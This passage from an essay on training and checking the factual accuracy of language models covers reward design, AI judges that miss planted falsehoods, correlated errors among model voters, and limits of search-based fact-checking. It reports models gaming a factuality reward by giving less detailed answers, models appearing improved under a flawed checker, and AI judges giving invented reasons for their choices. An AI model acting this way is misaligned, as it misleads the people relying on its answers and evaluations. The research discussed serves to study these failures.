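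Both answers in each pair came from the model itself. This avoids the problem in the FLAME experiments, where training a model to prefer texts with facts it didn't know added many errors to its answers.

A model can raise its precision score by saying less. Suppose it could make ten claims about a person, with a 95% chance of being right on each of five and a 70% chance on each of the other five. If it states all ten, its expected precision is 82.5%. If it states only the first five, its expected precision rises to 95%, but the reader loses three or four true facts. Min and colleagues warn of this and give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never mentions how she became queen.

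Adding up points gives a different result from averaging. If each supported claim earns one point and each unsupported claim loses one, the five surer claims have an expected score of 4.5, and all ten have an expected score of 6.5. The model then does best by stating every claim that is more likely true than false. But a sum can reward padding with safe trivia, so a developer also has to reward relevance.

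In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Xilun Chen, Ilia Kulikov and colleagues at Meta applied reinforcement learning to models that reason before they answer. When they used an automatic factuality score alone as the reward, the models learned to write less detailed or less relevant answers. They then used a reward that combined factual precision, level of detail and relevance. On six tests of long answers, the new reward lowered the rate of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points and raised the level of detail by 23%.

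*TruthRL* (2025) trains models on questions with short answers, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This matches Kalai's scoring rule with a threshold of 50%. The paper reports 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Under this rule, a model that is 45% sure of 1494 should decline to answer. If its confidence is well calibrated, it will withhold a correct answer in 45% of such cases. Many users would accept that when asking about a drug dose but find it annoying when asking a pub quiz question.

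These gains depend on checking answers against sources outside the model, either retrieved passages or answer keys. If the checker marks a plausible falsehood as true, training rewards it just as it would if a human rater had made the mistake, and the model will then appear to have improved when tested with the same checker.

### False statements that AI judges miss

Instead of a full fact-checker, many developers use a simpler tool that researchers call an AI judge. This is a single language model that reads the whole answer and grades it, without splitting it into claims or searching for evidence.

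Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, tested whether judges notice false statements in otherwise good answers. They took answers that people had rated highly, mostly to questions about Korean culture, and had a person insert false information. The changes ranged from a word to a paragraph. Three reviewers checked each change, and the researchers kept the 54 answers in which all three recognised the error.

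| Test, out of 54 answers | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Found the error when shown only the altered answer | 9 | 9 |
| Found the error when shown the altered and original answers together | 26 | 32 |
| Preferred the original when shown both | 36 | 37 |

The judges almost always missed single-word changes, the kind most like plausible falsehoods. When shown only the altered answer, GPT-4o found one of 34 such changes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found none. The side-by-side test was easier because the difference between the two texts showed where to look. Even then, GPT-4o gave invented reasons for its choice in 13 cases and Claude in 16. Two reward models preferred the original in only 43% and 39% of the pairs, though with 54 pairs these results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

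Son and colleagues altered 88 answers but discarded 34 of them because the reviewers couldn't identify the error either. Some of those changes may not have been clearly false, but others were probably the kind of plausible falsehood that people miss. The judges therefore did poorly on the errors that people found easier to identify.

Newer AI judges do much better when they compare two answers directly. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to plant errors in answers to difficult prompts by swapping cause and effect, removing an essential detail, replacing a name or reversing a condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the original over the altered answer in 97% to 99% of cases. However, a related Gemini model had planted the errors, and the prompts included programming and mathematics, where a strong model can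 often work out the right answer. A false date from Korean history might still be harder to detect, and in ordinary use a judge has no unaltered version to compare with.

### Many models with the same mistake

A developer can try to catch one model's mistakes by having several others vote on its answers. Voting helps much less if the models make correlated errors, because Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters err independently, whether they are people or models.

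In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined the answers of 37 language models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, he counted how often they chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. Every pair did so more often than chance would predict, most by a very wide margin.

Newer models still share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 15 models that answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without web access. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

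A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often failed to pick out a correct answer that was among the models' responses.

Manrique and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that voting doesn't help. The average model scored about 75%, and the majority vote was more accurate than eleven of the fifteen models, so a developer who didn't know which model was best would have benefited from voting. But a majority vote of 15 independent models with that average accuracy would have scored about 98%, so shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy far more than its difference from Gemini suggests.

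Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much a group of AI judges is worth when their errors overlap. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much statistical evidence as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The researchers built ten judges from five smaller models with two prompts each and had them choose the better of two answers. Their average correlation was 0.206, so the ten were worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges. With the same correlation, n_eff can never rise above 1/ρ, however many judges the developer adds, so even a thousand would be worth fewer than five. (The formula describes how uncertain the average verdict is, and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.)

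More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their error correlation was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than their average of 92%. Using judges from different companies seems to help less than a developer might expect.

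Adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the amount of independent evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models alone. Hossain and colleagues also tried giving less weight to agreement between judges with similar errors. On eight sets of factual claims, neither of their two methods beat a plain majority vote. As with human raters, we can't tell from the votes alone which agreements rest on a shared mistake.

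Hossain's judges mostly compared whole answers, and some of their shared errors may be about quality or safety rather than facts. The Colombian test measures knowledge more directly, and its result supports the same conclusion.

### What search adds and where it stops

Defenders of automatic checking can reply that these tests mostly measured what models had memorized, while a proper fact-checker looks things up. Even if every model has learned the wrong date for a treaty, a checker can still catch the error by finding a page with the correct date.

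Min's experiments support this reply. They had ChatGPT label claims from biographies, first from memory and then with passages from Wikipedia.

| Author of the biographies | Supported, according to freelancers | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |

When ChatGPT checked claims from memory, it must have approved at least 69% of InstructGPT's unsupported claims and 76% of its own, because approving every supported claim would not account for all its approvals. When it had passages to consult, its estimates came within about seven points of the freelancers'. ChatGPT is an old model, but the comparison shows why a checker needs a source of facts other than its own training.

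Search doesn't help when nobody has published the fact. No public page shows which clause a summary of a private contract left out, or what a patient's latest blood test found. A developer can give the checker the contract or the test result, but someone has to know that the answer depends on it. Two of the hardest Colombian questions were about an administrative resolution whose text the models hadn't received, and at most one of the 15 models answered each correctly.

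Automatic checkers have difficulty with obscure claims that their source doesn't mention. In Min's data, Perplexity AI wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which his Wikipedia page doesn't mention. A checker that rejects such claims will penalise some that are true, and training on its verdicts would steer the model towards well-known facts. But if it accepts them, it will approve invented details. A larger source leaves fewer claims unmentioned but includes more unreliable pages.

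The assumption that the source doesn't contradict itself fails for disputed matters. All 15 models failed a Colombian question about when the criminal law begins to protect life, and Manrique and colleagues attribute this failure to contested legal doctrine. A search could find respectable authors on each side, and a true-or-false verdict would then depend on which the search engine ranked first. Min and colleagues say that FActScore isn't suitable for such claims.

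Recent events are a milder problem. One hard question depended on a 2024 ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court, issued after the models' training data ended. A search engine would probably find the ruling now. But in the first hours after a ruling or an accident, the only pages about it may be early reports that repeat each other's mistakes.

A model given relevant documents can still misread them. Manrique and colleagues cite an earlier study of commercial legal research tools in the United States. The tools retrieve documents before they answer, but they still answered incorrectly 17% to 33% of the time.

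### What users notice

Some of the missing facts may come from the people who use the answers. For example, a programmer who runs the suggested code and gets an error learns of a problem that neither a rater nor an AI judge could see in the text.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied feedback from real conversations in which users had repeated a request or pointed out a mistake. They had Gemini 3 Flash discard feedback that reflected only one user's wishes, such as wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe, which left about half. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised the faulty answers, with and without seeing the feedback.

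Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% with feedback and 26% without. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions. It chose the fixed answer in just 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. In the rest, it called a tie or chose the answer that still had the problem.

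A judge that could spot planted errors almost perfectly often failed to recognise a correction prompted by a real user. One explanation is that the planted-error test changed almost nothing else, while the two revisions also differed in style. When the researchers sorted the improvements in the experiment with planted errors, they found more changes of substance with feedback and more changes of style without it.

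Another explanation is that the judge has the same gap as the model that wrote the answer. In one test of this, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions of answers with planted errors. It picked the corrected revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, but only 72.2% when it needed feedback. A model seems to be worse at judging mistakes it can't correct itself, and training on its verdicts would leave those mistakes in place.

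The results from real conversations are less reliable than those from planted errors. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each revision had fixed the user's problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check on real conversations (0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). They also didn't train any model on the feedback, so they haven't shown that the benefit would last beyond the revised answer.

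Users can also be wrong. Someone who believes that the treaty dates from 1498 may "correct" a chatbot that gave 1494, and a model trained to follow such corrections would learn the wrong date. User feedback is probably most reliable when the user has tried the answer and seen the result, as when code crashes or a link doesn't open. For other factual complaints, a developer could treat the feedback as a reason to search, then judge the answer by the evidence found.

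### Testing the checkers

An automatic checker still depends on people, because researchers need correct verdicts to test it. Min and colleagues measured their checker against freelancers' labels. When they re-examined 30 claims by Perplexity AI that the freelancers had marked as unsupported, they found that three of the labels were wrong. The DeepFact study showed that even specialists' labels can be unreliable.

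When nearly all models choose the same answer and the answer key disagrees, the question or its key may be faulty. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of them, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley stresses that such cases are exceptional.

Agreement between the models and a label does not show that the label is correct. Nahum and colleagues re-examined only the labels that conflicted with the models' answers and kept the rest as gold. If the original annotators and the models both marked a false statement as true, that label therefore counted as correct.

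Planting errors avoids part of this problem, because the person who changes a true date knows that the new one is false. Such tests need to keep the errors that reviewers overlook, after someone has confirmed them against a reliable source. The 34 altered answers that Son and colleagues discarded may have included some of the best test cases for plausible falsehoods.
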